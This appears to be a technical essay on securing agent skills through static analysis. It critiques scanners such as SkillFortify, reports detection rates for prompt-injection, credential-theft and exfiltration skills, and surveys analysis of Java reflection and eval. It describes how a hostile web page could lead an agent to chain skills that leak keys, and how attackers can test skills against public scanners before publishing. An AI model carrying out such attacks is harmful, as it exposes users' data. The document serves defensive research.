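*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, by Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, presents SkillFortify, a scanner with its own soundness theorem. It uses a lattice of four access levels, NONE, READ, WRITE and ADMIN, each of which includes the ones before it. A skill's capability set assigns one level to each of eight resources: the file system, the network, environment variables, the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. There are only 4⁸ = 65,536 such sets, so the analysis needs no widening.

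These sets are coarse because they contain no file paths or host names. The report script and a script that overwrites data.csv both need WRITE on the file system, so an operator cannot permit one without the other. Fetching a web page counts as READ on the network, even though a script can send out a password in the address it fetches.

SkillFortify infers the levels from features of the text. For example, a web address implies at least READ on the network, a method for sending data such as POST implies WRITE, and a shell command implies WRITE on the shell. The scanner then compares the inferred level for each resource r, written Cap_I(r), with the declared level, Cap_D(r). According to Theorem 4.9, if no inferred level exceeds the declared one, then no run of the skill accesses any resource above its declared level. For an access to r at level ℓ, the proof is the chain

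ℓ ⊑ Cap_I(r) ⊑ Cap_D(r),

where ⊑ means "is at most". It has the same form as E(p) ⊆ Ê(p) ⊆ D. The scanner checks the right-hand step by comparing the two sets. The left-hand step holds only if every access in every run corresponds to some feature of the text that the scanner recognises.

Bhardwaj's supporting lemma does not establish this, because it covers only program states that match a detected pattern and leaves out any access that matches none. The lemma is meant to show that the level assigned to a detected pattern is high enough, but as worded it would hold even for a rule that changed nothing.

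Bhardwaj acknowledges this limit, describing the implementation as sound with respect to "the operations it extracts", which are the commands, web addresses, environment variables and code blocks that it finds in the skill. The theorem therefore does not cover a command that a script assembles from pieces, an address that it reads from a file, or the call `number(amount)`.

Bhardwaj contrasts this with Astrée, the analyser of flight software. Astrée's guarantee is stronger because it has a sound rule for every construct in the C programs that it accepts. Bhardwaj instead attributes the difference to the property Astrée checks, the absence of run-time errors, and says that this is decidable from the program text. No algorithm can decide that property for programs in general.

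SkillFortify does not return ⊤ even for an `eval` that it detects, because none of its published inference rules raises a capability level for dynamic code. A separate search for dangerous patterns reports dynamic code evaluation as a high-severity finding, but this does not change the inferred set. The condition of Theorem 4.9 can therefore hold for a script that contains a visible `eval`, so an operator needs to check both results.

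Without ⊤, a clean result is also harder to interpret. A result of ⊤ would show the operator that the script contains something outside the analyser's model. When SkillFortify reports no violations, the operator cannot tell whether it modelled every operation in the script or missed the most important one.

### The 20 malicious skills that SkillFortify missed

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 computer-generated skills, 270 malicious and 270 benign. The malicious skills cover 13 types of attack based on documented incidents and earlier research. A skill counted as flagged if the scanner reported at least one finding of medium severity or higher.

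SkillFortify flagged 250 malicious skills and no benign ones. Its precision, the share of flagged skills that were malicious, was therefore 100%. Its recall, the share of malicious skills that it flagged, was 250/270, or 92.6%. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 96.15%. The results by attack type account for all 20 misses:

| Type of attack | Skills | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency confusion | 8 | 8 |
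| Typosquatting | 8 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 24 | 3 |
| Sending data out over HTTP | 30 | 2 |
| Sending data out over DNS | 18 | 1 |
| Theft of credentials | 30 | 1 |
| Encoded or obfuscated code | 26 | 1 |
| Six other types | 126 | 0 |

Twelve of the misses involve deceptive names. In typosquatting, an attacker gives a skill almost the same name as a popular one. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a skill under the name of an organisation's private skill. A scanner cannot reliably detect either from the skill's own content, because it must compare the name with those of other skills.

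The other eight misses are failures to recognise harmful content. Three of these skills contain instructions meant to manipulate the model, four steal data or credentials, and one hides its code. Of the 20 missed skills, 14 are configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Such a file may contain little more than one command and its arguments, so there is little for a pattern to match.

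The perfect precision is due more to the benign skills than to the theorem. Bhardwaj generated them without any malicious behaviour, whereas real skills routinely start interpreters and contact servers. Soundness limits what an analyser misses, not how often it raises a false alarm. Later passages of the paper state this correctly, but an earlier one claims that Theorem 4.9 guarantees that every finding is genuine. The benchmark does not test the theorem, because its labels record whether a skill is malicious, not whether it exceeds its declared capabilities.

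Bhardwaj had expected information-flow analysis to catch attacks that patterns miss, but it added no detections. The rule in this experiment only looked for skills that both encode data in Base64 (a way of writing any data as ordinary characters) and contact an outside server. It fired 44 times on the malicious skills, but as Bhardwaj notes, every skill in the benchmark with that combination also matched a pattern. Because the rule was so narrow, the result is weak evidence about information-flow analysis in general.

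### Where other scanners reach their limits

In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) set out to map which attacks static detection misses. Their scanner, published in August 2026, scores each skill from 0 to 100 in five stages. It counts dangerous keywords, measures how unusual the distribution of bytes is, and looks for code that reads a secret, transforms it and sends it out. It also checks for odd combinations of libraries and compares the skill's description with its code. It flags any skill that scores 25 or more.

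The researchers tested the scanner on 2,000 real skills that they treated as benign and 266 malicious ones, most of which they made by inserting attacks into real skills. At the threshold of 25, it flagged 166 malicious skills and about 96 benign ones, which gives a recall of 62.4% and a precision of 63.4%. In five-fold cross-validation, precision was 89.4% and recall was almost the same. These results are well below SkillFortify's, perhaps partly because the benign skills are real.

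The scanner's detection rate varied widely by type of attack. It caught 26 of 28 skills that sent data out and 26 of 28 that hid their payload by steganography (concealing it inside other data). It caught only 13 of 29 encoded payloads, 8 of 19 attacks that ran a binary program, and 8 of 29 that used a remote script. In these three groups, the harmful code is usually not readable in the package. Stronger disguises such as steganography were easier to detect, partly because they produce unusual bytes.

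The scanner caught none of the 11 skills that destroy files or permissions on the user's machine. These skills call ordinary library functions such as `shutil.rmtree`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Chen and colleagues conclude that distinguishing such calls from a legitimate clean-up requires knowing what the script deletes and why, which they consider beyond syntactic analysis.

That is true of a scanner that must judge whether a skill is malicious, but a check against declared effects does not have to judge intent. `shutil.rmtree` deletes a folder and its contents, and D either permits that deletion or doesn't. If the analyser cannot work out which folder the script will delete, it must assume it could be any folder, and the script fails the check unless D permits deleting any folder. So the score of 0 out of 11 comes mainly from requiring the scanner to judge malice.

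Conversely, a skill can be free of malicious intent and still contain commands whose effects static analysis cannot bound. Taneja and Weber examined 29,257 skills that three scanners and a language-model judge on ClawHub had all rated clean. In 705 of them, they found documented instructions for actions that many operators forbid, and in 658 the action was to fetch code from the internet and run it. They checked 100 of the 705 by hand and judged 92 to be correct detections, none with any sign of malicious intent. One publisher was responsible for 506 of the 705, mostly by repeating the same installation command. The clean ratings may all be correct, but a downloaded script can have any effect, so a sound analyser would have to answer ⊤ for a command that fetches and runs one.

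Scanners also often flag different skills. OpenClaw, the agent framework that ClawHub serves, compared the registry's three scanners on 67,453 skill versions, and Taneja and Weber report the results. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both, and 81.9% of all flagged skills were flagged by only one of the three. A clean result from one scanner is therefore weak evidence that another would find nothing.

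Another limit is that skills can be harmless separately but harmful together. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, October 2026) describes a backup skill that copies a user's keys into a shared folder and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder. An attacker who controls a web page that the agent reads could induce the agent to run the first skill and then the second. Method A could correctly pass both skills, since each has only the effects it declares.

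The scanner looks for connections between skills through shared files, environment variables and calls from one skill to another. On a benchmark with 267 risky sets of skills, the deterministic part found 146 (54.7% recall) and flagged no harmless sets. When a language model proposed further connections, recall rose to 99.2%, with a false-positive rate of 7.0%. A validation step then reduced the false-positive rate to 2.4% and recall to 95.4%. The model helps because some connections exist only in the prose instructions, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all.

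Validation had an even larger effect when the scanner checked skills one at a time, reducing the false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6% with a recall of 96.0%. The validator compares each warning with the evidence in the skill and discards those it finds unsupported. A sound analyser cannot reduce false alarms this way, because it can discard a warning only after proving that the flagged behaviour is impossible.

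### The case for scanners

The makers of these scanners value speed because registries hold far more skills than people can review. Chen and colleagues report that their scanner processes 142 skills per second, while a language model reviews about one. They propose running the scanner first and sending a model only the roughly 2% of skills that the scanner cannot settle, which they estimate would cut the cost of model review about 50-fold. SkillFortify scanned its 540 test skills in 0.29 seconds, fast enough for a developer to run it before saving each change to a project.

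They also want few false positives, because developers who see too many warnings stop reading them, as Bhardwaj points out. Chen and colleagues scanned 138,133 real skills and flagged only 1.75%. The highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools, which necessarily contain dangerous-looking code. But the scan covered only the SKILL.md files, and malicious code is more likely to be in the scripts.

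Scanners can also find problems outside the scripts, and they report where the problems are, which is much more useful to maintainers than ⊤. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories and reported 59 findings, of which three analysts confirmed 53. The team built working attacks for the 41 vulnerabilities among them and notified the maintainers about the ten of medium or high severity.

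This is a good reason to use scanners to decide which skills to review first, but a clean scan does not justify letting a script run without approval. A scanner with 95% recall misses one malicious skill in 20, and an attacker can test a new skill against a public scanner before publishing it.

### Scanned text and executed commands

All of these scanners examine files, but an agent that follows a skill's instructions also writes its own commands. Taneja and Weber's experiment, published in September 2026 and introduced in the previous section, compares the two. They selected 40 skills, one from each publisher, that the registry's scanners had all rated clean and whose code blocks contained something more specific than a generic shell command. Only about 1% of the publishers' first skills met the second condition. A crash in their recording program left them with 39 skills.

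Their pattern-based tool assigned every code block and every executed command to one of 33 classes, such as remote execution, access to credentials or generic shell command. They report two runs of the experiment:

| Executed commands | Latest run | Earlier run |
|---|---|---|
| Word for word from the document | 2 (1.4%) | 3 (3.2%) |
| Recomposed, but of a class in the document | 92 (63.9%) | 56 (60.2%) |
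| Of a class in no code block of the document | 50 (34.7%) | 34 (36.6%) |
| All commands | 144 | 93 |
| Skills | 39 | 40 |

Taneja and Weber did not keep the program that produced the earlier run, so nobody can check its figures. They released the program and every command for the latest run. The share of commands from an absent class does not differ detectably between the two runs (p = 0.78).

They say it would be a strawman to present the top row as proof that static analysis is blind. The row shows that a list of approved command strings would fail, because agents add flags, redirect output and combine steps. Their own claim is based on the 34.7%, though they note that all 50 of those commands were in the generic class.

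Even the 34.7% is hard to interpret. The tool classifies each code block by its most serious command, so an ordinary command in the same block as a risky installation does not count as a generic command in the document. If the agent then runs that ordinary command separately, it may count as belonging to a class missing from the document, which could make the documents look less complete than they are.

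The 50 commands may also include more serious ones, because the tool assigns any command it does not recognise to the generic class. In one case, the documented installation downloaded a script and ran it in a single line. When this failed, the agent downloaded the script to a file and displayed it. If the agent had then run the file, the tool would probably have missed the danger, as it did in all three tests that split downloading and running into separate commands.

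How an agent acts on a document also depends on the model. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, confirmed 1,182 contradictions in 575 skills, such as documentation that describes a feature missing from the code. They then built 49 tasks around such contradictions and gave them to agents based on three models. Across 441 runs, the agents read the skill 97.1% of the time, but following the contradiction led to failure in 30% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, 24% with Qwen3.6-35B and 12% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These contradictions are mistakes rather than attacks, so the percentages do not measure security risk. They do show that the same flaw can cause one agent to fail while another works around it, and a scan of the skill alone cannot predict this difference.

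## Java: working out which method a reflective call reaches

Metere's strict rule returns ⊤ for every reachable reflective construct, while a scanner usually treats a construct it doesn't recognise as doing nothing. A third option is to work out what the construct will do. In Java this mostly means finding the method that a reflective call will run, and researchers have worked on it for more than 20 years. *Challenges for static analysis of Java reflection* (Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju, 2017) reports that until 2005 researchers considered reflection out of bounds for static analysis and relied instead on programmers' annotations or on observing programs as they ran.

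### A class and a method looked up by name

An ordinary Java call names its method in the program text. A reflective call looks up a class and then a method by name, and the program can compute both names as it runs. Suppose that a Java version of the report script has read data.csv and holds the total as text. It could choose the output format like this:

```java
String name = args.length > 0 ? "JsonReport" : "CsvReport";
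Class<?> c = Class.forName(name);
Method m = c.getMethod("write", String.class);
m.invoke(null, total);
```

`args` holds whatever the user typed after the program's name. If the user typed anything, `name` becomes "JsonReport"; otherwise it becomes "CsvReport". `Class.forName` finds the class with that name, `getMethod` finds its `write` method, which takes one string, and `invoke` runs that method with `total` as its argument. In this example, `CsvReport.write` writes `out/summary.csv`, and `JsonReport.write` writes `out/summary.json`.

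Looking up a class with `Class.forName` also runs the class's initialiser if the program has not used the class before. *Reflection Analysis for Java* (Livshits, Whaley and Lam, 2005) describes programs that call `Class.forName` only to run the initialiser, for example to start a database driver. Looking up a class could therefore delete a file, even if the program never calls any of the class's methods.

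### Tracking the strings

The constant propagation that handled `DEBUG = False` is too coarse for this program. It records at most one value per variable, so joining two different strings gives "any string". An analyser that records small sets of strings gets {"CsvReport", "JsonReport"} for `name`, so it finds two candidate methods. If neither initialiser has effects, the computed set of effects is "read data.csv", "write out/summary.csv" and "write out/summary.json".

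If D permits reading data.csv and writing anywhere in out/, the program passes even though it uses reflection. If D permits only reading data.csv, the analyser rejects the program and can report the undeclared write to out/summary.json, which is far more useful to the operator than ⊤.

Now let the name come from a file:

```java
String name = Files.readString(Path.of("format.txt")).trim();
```

The analyser can now record only "any string", so `Class.forName` may load any class on the class path, the list of places where Java looks for compiled code. Knowing that the method must be called `write` helps little, because the class's initialiser runs before `getMethod` checks whether the class has such a method. If someone can add classes to the class path, the program can have any effect, and ⊤ is the only sound answer. Even a fixed class path has too many candidates for a useful result. Each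 of the six programs that Livshits and colleagues studied had more than 50,000 classes available, including those in Java's standard library.

In large programs the string and the lookup are often far apart, perhaps in different files. Livshits and colleagues connect them with a points-to analysis, which computes the objects that each variable may refer to. If the argument of a `Class.forName` call may refer to a string that names a class t, the call may return t. The analysis uses similar rules to trace t to the places where the program creates an object or invokes a method. Each newly found method may pass strings to other lookups, so the analysis repeats these steps until it finds nothing new.

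The researchers call a lookup fully resolved if every string that can reach it is a constant in the program, partially resolved if some of the strings come from outside, and unresolved if they all do. One lookup in Java's XML library is partially resolved because a single caller passes a constant, while others pass names from sources such as settings files. A gate must treat such a call as ⊤, because the unknown names could make it reach any method.

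The results below are for six popular open-source programs totaling about 643,000 lines of code. The last two columns give the number of methods in the call graph, first with reflection ignored and then after the researchers supplied the missing class names by hand.

| Program | `forName` calls | Fully resolved | Left open | Methods, reflection ignored | Methods, names supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
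| jgap | 28 | 20 | 8 | 1,013 | 6,676 |
| freetts | 30 | 21 | 9 | 1,357 | 5,499 |
| gruntspud | 142 | 115 | 27 | 7,321 | 14,368 |
| jedit | 161 | 142 | 19 | 11,230 | 16,003 |
| columba | 105 | 89 | 16 | 5,636 | 12,001 |
| jfreechart | 104 | 91 | 13 | 5,374 | 12,111 |

String tracking fully resolved 478 of the 570 calls, or 84%. Most of these were easy to resolve because programmers often write the class name right next to the lookup. A much simpler analysis that never looked beyond a single method fully resolved 469 of the 561 calls it found.

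The 84% would not help a gate much, because every program has at least eight open calls, and a gate that returned ⊤ for each would reject all six programs. The string-tracking analyser instead assumes that unresolved calls have no targets. This gives a usable call graph, but the computed effects are no longer an over-approximation.

### Casts as clues

Programs often use an object created by reflection in a way that reveals its type:

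```java
Object o = Class.forName(name).newInstance();
Exporter e = (Exporter) o;
```

The second line casts the object to `Exporter`, which raises an error at run time if the object isn't one. If the cast never fails, `name` must hold the name of `Exporter` or one of its subtypes. If only two of these classes can be instantiated, `CsvExporter` and `JsonExporter`, the analyser has two candidates, even if the name comes from a file.

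How much a cast narrows the candidate classes depends on the type. In gruntspud, a graphical version-control client, one cast left a single candidate. A lookup in Java's character-set library had 53 candidates, all of which could occur. Casts to very general types such as `Cloneable` leave many irrelevant candidates. Some objects are not cast within the same method, so the technique cannot narrow down their class.

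Livshits and colleagues assume that the analyser has every class the program can load (a "closed world"), that `Class.forName` returns the class with the requested name, and that casts succeed. They checked the assumption about names by monitoring large applications and found no violations. The closed-world assumption fails when a program downloads or generates a class.

The assumption about casts is a poor fit for a check on effects, because `newInstance` runs the class's constructor, the code that sets up a new object, before Java reaches the cast. Someone who controls the file could name an unrelated class whose constructor deletes data.csv, and the cast would fail only after the deletion. Programmers rarely intend such a crash, so the assumption is reasonable for a bug-finder, but a gate that relies on it would miss an effect that an attacker can cause deliberately.

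A person can resolve the remaining calls by listing the classes that each one may load. Livshits and colleagues spent about ten hours doing this for the six programs. The lists had between 964 and 1,342 entries per program, but they covered only 40 different calls in all. When the analysis also used casts, only 14 calls needed a list. Nearly all of the 40 calls were in libraries, so much of this work could be done once and shared, which would help a gate that checks many scripts using the same libraries.

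Lists for a program's own settings go out of date more easily. The text editor jedit includes an interpreter for macros, small scripts that users can write or download. Livshits and colleagues searched its 125 supplied macros and found that one lookup could create objects of 65 types. They note that a new macro may make that list incomplete. An operator who relies on such a list therefore has to keep both the program and the files the list came from unchanged.

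Once the lists were complete, the call graphs also contained more methods, from 1.43 times as many for jedit to 6.58 times as many for jgap. Each additional method can add effects to Ê(p), even if the program never calls it. Even a finite list of candidates can therefore produce an effect set too large to fit within D.

### Clues from arguments, and a list of unresolved calls

String tracking was still the mainstream approach when Li, Tan and Xue (2017), in *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection*, presented an analyser called SOLAR. They had examined 1,423 reflective calls in 16 programs. The names in such calls, they point out, may be encrypted or come from settings files or the internet, so the analyser needs other clues. The program's use of a reflective call and its result can provide them:

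```java
Object r = m.invoke(shop, order);
Invoice i = (Invoice) r;
```

Suppose the analyser hasn't identified which method `m` stands for, but has established that `shop` is a `Shop` and `order` is an `Order`. The method must accept a single `Order`. Unless it is static, it must also belong to `Shop` or a type that `Shop` inherits from. A static method, such as `write` in the report example, runs without an object, so Java ignores `shop` and static methods of unrelated classes remain candidates. The cast suggests that the method returns an `Invoice`.

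An analyser of effects can use the argument types to discard candidate methods, but not the type the result is cast to. Java checks the arguments before it starts the method, so a method that cannot accept an `Order` never runs, and the analyser can safely exclude it. Java checks the cast after the method has run, when any effects have already happened. The cast doesn't even exclude methods that return nothing, such as one that cancels the order, because `invoke` then returns Java's empty value `null`, which passes any cast.

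SOLAR also reports which reflective calls it may have resolved unsoundly or too imprecisely. Li, Tan and Xue argue that without such a report, users cannot tell how far to trust a result, since a bug detector that reports no bugs may have overlooked much of the program. Users can then add short annotations at the listed calls and rerun the analysis until the result meets their needs.

A gate could use this list without any annotations. It would return ⊤ for any call listed as possibly unsoundly resolved and use the candidates for every other call. This is sound if the list is complete and the analyser's assumptions hold. Li, Tan and Xue likewise say that users can reason about SOLAR's soundness when "some reasonable assumptions" are met.

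### Recorded runs and heap snapshots

Running a program that reads a class name from a file reveals the name. TamiFlex, a set of tools by Bodden, Sewe and colleagues (2010), logs the reflective calls a program makes. A static analyser can then treat each one as an ordinary call to the logged target. *Taming Reflection*, the follow-up paper by Bodden and colleagues, calls this a "partial but often effective solution".

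In the report example, suppose format.txt contains "CsvReport" during the recorded run. The log then has one target, `CsvReport.write`, and the analyser computes two reads, of data.csv and format.txt, and one write, to out/summary.csv. If D contains these three effects, the program passes. If somebody later changes format.txt to "JsonReport", the same program writes an undeclared file.

Let X be the set of inputs someone tried, and let Ê_X(p) be the effects the analyser computes using the logs. The check still establishes Ê_X(p) ⊆ D. But E(p) ⊆ Ê_X(p) is no longer guaranteed, because E(p) includes the effects on inputs outside X. Adding more recorded runs can only enlarge Ê_X(p), and the analyser can't tell when there are enough. Unlike the summaries of an abstract interpreter, the result depends on who tested the program and how thoroughly.

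An attacker can exploit this by writing a program that does nothing harmful until the recording ends. The method also requires running the script before anyone has checked it, which a gate is supposed to prevent. A sandbox could contain that first run, but the run would still not show what the script does with other inputs.

HeapDL, the tool presented in *Heaps Don't Lie* (Grech, Fourtounis and colleagues, 2017), collects more information from each run by taking snapshots of the heap, the part of memory where a running program keeps its objects. The paper describes a program that reads about 1,000 class names from a file and uses three of them in one run. A log of reflective calls contains only those three targets, but a snapshot contains all the names, so the analyser can consider every class. Snapshots can also capture the results of code that a Java analyser can't read, such as a library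 written in C.

The researchers measured how well each method predicts runs on new inputs. They gave both tools the same recorded run, and then compared the resulting call graphs with the calls that happened in other runs. On a standard collection of Java benchmarks, the analyser with HeapDL found a median of 99.5% of those calls, compared with 76.9% with TamiFlex. (More precisely, they counted edges, which are pairs of a place in the program and a method it calls.)

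These figures measure recall, the share of real calls that the call graph contains. *Systematic Evaluation of the Unsoundness of Call Graph Construction Algorithms for Java* (2018) notes that researchers understand the precision of call graphs well but not their recall, and that malware often uses reflection to hide what it does. The calls missing from a graph may therefore be the ones that matter most. A recall of 99.5% is excellent for a tool that helps programmers explore their code, but for a gate, one missing edge in 200 is enough to hide a deletion. The new runs also used ordinary benchmark inputs rather than inputs chosen to reach a missing edge.

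### How often real programs break the assumptions

Landman and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They used a sampling tool to select 461 open-source Java projects that differed in size, age, activity and number of contributors. The projects contained 79.4 million lines of code, and the researchers could analyse all but four of the projects.

All but 17 projects used Java's reflection library. Many uses are harmless, such as printing the name of a class in a log message. But 356 projects (78%) contained at least one operation that is hard to analyse, such as invoking a method or creating an object by reflection. The count covers only the projects' own code, so including their libraries could only raise the share.

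The researchers also reviewed 33 papers on static analysers that handle reflection, and extracted the assumptions and limitations that the papers reported. They then searched the projects for code that conflicts with them:

| Code that challenges the analysers | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Keeps classes, methods or fields in lists or arrays | 55% |
| Requests all the methods or fields of a class at once | 54% |
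| Picks out methods or fields in a loop by testing each one | 48% |
| Keeps classes, methods or fields in hash tables | 38% |
| Tries candidates in a loop and carries on after an error | 38% |
| Uses dynamic proxies | 21% |
| Carries on after a failed cast | 4% |

Some of the searches were exact. For each of the others, the researchers read ten matches and found that at least eight were real challenges. They designed the searches to avoid false matches even if this meant missing some cases, and they regard the shares as lower bounds.

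The first rows are a problem because many analysers merge all the elements of a list or table into one summary. If a program stores 20 methods in a list and calls the third, such an analyser has to allow for the call reaching any of the 20. This is still sound, and it may be precise enough if all 20 have permitted effects. Analysers that ignore errors have a worse problem, because if a program tries another name after one lookup fails, they may miss the second lookup entirely.

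Dynamic proxies are harder still. A proxy is an object that passes every call made on it to one general method, which can determine what runs. In the source code, such a call looks like any other. All the analysers that Landman and colleagues reviewed assume that programs never create proxies, yet a fifth of the projects create them. A gate would have to treat creating a proxy as a reflective construct in its own right and return ⊤ unless it could analyse the general method.

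The 4% figure for failed casts supports using casts to find bugs in ordinary software. It provides little assurance for a gate, because an attacker can deliberately make a cast fail in a program whose author never expected it to.

These figures describe whole projects, many with thousands of lines, so they may greatly overstate how often a short script written by an agent would need reflection. Such a script can often avoid reflection easily. Landman and colleagues advise Java programmers to keep casts close to reflective calls and avoid proxies, and they note that all their suggestions require extra lines of code. An agent can write those lines with little effort. In the report example, an `if` with ordinary calls to `CsvReport.write` and `JsonReport.write` has the same effect, and the analyser then has no strings to track.

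### Why most analysers knowingly ignore reflection

In 2015 Livshits and other designers of analysers published a manifesto, *In Defense of Soundiness*, in Communications of the ACM. They wrote that every realistic whole-program analyser they knew of deliberately made some unsound choices. Such a tool, which they call "soundy", typically over-approximates most of the language but leaves out possible behaviours of a few difficult features, including reflection.

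The manifesto defends the practice on practical grounds. Designers could handle reflection soundly by assuming that it can do anything, but the results would usually be too imprecise to use. The imprecision also slows the analysis, which has to carry enormous sets of possible values through the rest of the program. In lecture slides, Yannis Smaragdakis, one of the manifesto's authors, considers returning every possible class for an unknown name and dismisses it as "Too imprecise".

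Ignoring a reflective call is sensible when the goal is to find bugs. If an analyser ignores the call and still finds ten real bugs elsewhere, programmers can fix all ten, and any bug behind the call is no worse than it was before. Assuming that the call could do anything might produce thousands of false alarms, and nobody would find the ten real bugs among them.

A gate uses the analysis differently, letting a script run without anyone's approval when there are no findings. If the analyser has ignored a reflective call, the lack of findings is no evidence about what that call does. The manifesto lists security analyses among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness, which is reasonable for a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in a company's own code. But it treats program verifiers as a separate case, and a gate that must miss nothing belongs with them. A later comment in Communications of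 the ACM also accepts soundiness as a compromise, but maintains that false alarms generally do less damage than missed errors.

The manifesto also asks researchers to state exactly which features their analysers handle unsoundly, and to measure how much this affects the results. With such a list, a soundy analyser could be part of a gate. It could analyse ordinary code as before, but return ⊤ whenever it reached a listed feature instead of skipping it. As with Method A, it would not need to analyse anything past the first such feature, because the ⊤ already causes a rejection. The list would have to include everything the analyser ignores. For Java, the manifesto mentions reflection, code loaded at run time and native code (code compiled for the processor, often from C). Native code is especially awkward because Java's own library depends on it. Grech and colleagues counted over 6,000 native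 methods in one version of that library, so a gate would need trusted summaries for the ones that scripts commonly use.

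## JavaScript and Python: analysing code that is built from strings

A reflective call in Java selects a method from an existing class, so an analyser that has all the classes can at least list the candidates. `eval` in JavaScript and `exec` in Python run the code in a string, which the program may have built just before the call. An analyser can't list every program such a call might run, because there are infinitely many possible strings.

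An abstract interpreter follows a program's control-flow graph, which shows the points in the program and the steps between them. When a program runs a string as code, it adds points and steps that are not in its text. Arceri, Dalla Preda and colleagues (2017) explain in *SEA* that the graph and the analyser's equations therefore change while the program runs.

The new code can also change what the old code means. Suppose the report script runs this line before its loop:

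```python
exec("float = eval")
```

The line itself changes nothing outside the program, but from then on `float(amount)` runs the second column of data.csv as code. An analyser must therefore work out the effects of the string and also track its assignments through the rest of the script. JavaScript has the same problem. *The Eval that Men Do* (Richards, Hammer and colleagues, 2011) reports that code run by `eval` can add methods to existing objects and redefine built-in ones such as `Array`.

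### What websites used `eval` for

In March 2011 Richards and colleagues recorded how popular websites used `eval`, using a browser they had modified. They browsed each of the top 100 sites by hand for one to five minutes. For the top 10,000, a program loaded each page and recorded 30 seconds. In a further round, it also clicked at random.

| | By hand, top 100 | Page loads, top 10,000 | Random clicks, top 10,000 |
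|---|---|---|---|
| Sites using `eval` | 82% | 50% | 52% |
| Calls to `eval` | 7,078 | 158,994 | 384,286 |
| Calls that only read a variable or property | 8% | 27% | 24% |
| Strings that fit none of the researchers' categories | 18% | 29% | 33% |

The 50% and 52% probably include other ways of running strings, because a later breakdown in the same paper puts `eval` itself at 23% and 31% of sites. JavaScript code can also pass a string to `setTimeout`, which runs it after a delay, or write a new script into the page. `eval` accounted for a minority of all these uses, so an analyser that returns ⊤ only for `eval` would miss most of the code that these sites built while running.

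Between 22% and 37% of the strings that the sites passed to `eval` were JSON, a text format for data, or close variants of it. JSON is also valid JavaScript, so programmers used `eval` to read it. Other strings assigned a variable, called a function or loaded a library. The median call performed four operations, though the largest performed about 1.4 million. Only 7 to 8% of the calls changed global variables.

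Many uses were unnecessary. The German news site heute.de used this loop to find out which version of the Flash plugin a visitor had:

```javascript
for (var i = 2; i <= maxVersion; i++)
    if (eval("flash" + i + "Installed") == true)
        actualVersion = i;
```

The script had already stored the version number in a variable. It then created ten more variables, `flash2Installed` to `flash11Installed`, and used `eval` to search them for the same number. Richards and colleagues point out that a single ordinary assignment would have been enough.

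They estimate that most call sites could do without `eval`, apart from those that load libraries, call functions or fit no category. The categories they consider replaceable cover 76% of the strings in the recordings made by hand. They had hoped to show that programmers could replace `eval` altogether, but concluded that the data did not support this.

The recordings are now 15 years old. `JSON.parse`, which reads JSON without running it, was then a recent addition to the language, so the share of strings that are data has probably fallen. In *What We Eval in the Shadows*, a newer and much larger study, Goel, Donat-Bouillud and colleagues (2021) analysed 49,296,059 calls to `eval` from 240,327 scripts in 15,401 packages for R, a language for statistics. They found that its use was more pervasive than the earlier work had reported for JavaScript, and arguably more dangerous. They also have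 reason to believe that such use depends on the language and the kind of program, so neither study can replace a count of Python scripts.

### Rewriting the calls

If a call to `eval` has an ordinary equivalent, a tool can substitute it before the analysis starts. *Remedying the Eval that Men Do* (Jensen, Jonsson and Møller, 2012) presents a method that does this soundly and automatically for many common uses, implemented in the JavaScript analyser TAJS. According to Arceri and colleagues, the method works when TAJS can establish that the string is a constant, and in practice it handles only one level of `eval` inside `eval`. *Eval begone!*, a follow-up to the website study, presents a less automated tool, Evalorizer, which helps programmers replace unneeded calls. The researchers used it to remove `eval` from a real website.

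Richards and colleagues sorted the strings after the websites had run them, but a gate has to decide before the script starts, so the 76% doesn't measure how many calls an analyser could clear in advance. Their recordings do suggest that call sites are predictable, since only 399 of about 28,000 (1.4%) received strings from more than one category. But the recordings, like a log of reflective calls in Java, cover only the inputs that somebody tried.

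Rewriting the script can enforce such a guess. Suppose a tool guesses that a call always receives JSON, and replaces `eval(text)` with `JSON.parse(text)`. If somebody later supplies code instead of data, `JSON.parse` raises an error and the script stops without running that code. In Python, `json.loads` does the same job. This protection works only if the agent runs the rewritten script.

### From a string to a set of programs

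Where no simple replacement exists, the analyser can try to work out every string that may reach the call. The website recordings suggest that this may sometimes work. In the sessions conducted by hand, more than 3,000 of the 7,078 strings were constants joined together, and about 600 more were single constants.

(Some of these constants were less accessible than they sound. Google's pages received much of their data as constants inside scripts that they downloaded while running, so nobody analysing the original page would have seen them.)

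SEA, the analyser by Arceri and colleagues, represents the possible strings as a finite automaton. This is a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. A string belongs to the automaton if someone can spell it by following arrows from the start state to an end state. If the arrows form a loop, a finite diagram covers infinitely many strings. When the analysis arrives at a call that runs a string, SEA proceeds in four steps:

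1. It combines the characters into longer pieces, so that each arrow carries a whole statement or the opening or closing of a block.
2. It discards the pieces that cannot be valid code.
3. It converts what is left into a regular expression, a formula built from sequence, choice and repetition.
4. It turns the formula into a program. A choice becomes an `if` on a random number, and a repetition becomes a `while` on a random number.

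SEA then analyses this program in place of the call. Because the random numbers allow every choice, the new program can do anything the real string could make the script do, and perhaps more. It is an over-approximation written as code, so the ordinary rules of analysis apply to it.

Suppose that the report script chooses its output file like this:

```python
if short:
    code = 'path = "out/summary.csv"'
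else:
    code = 'path = "out/full.csv"'
exec(code)
```

As in the Java example, constant propagation would reduce the two values to "any string", which leads to ⊤. The automaton keeps both. It begins with the characters of `path = "out/`, forks into `summary` and `full`, and joins again for `.csv"`. It spells exactly two strings, so the analyser replaces `exec(code)` with:

```python
if unknown():
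    path = "out/summary.csv"
else:
    path = "out/full.csv"
```

Here `unknown()` stands for a value the analyser assumes nothing about. If the script then opens `path` for writing, Ê(p) contains a write to each of the two files. The script passes if D permits both writes, even though it runs `exec` every time.

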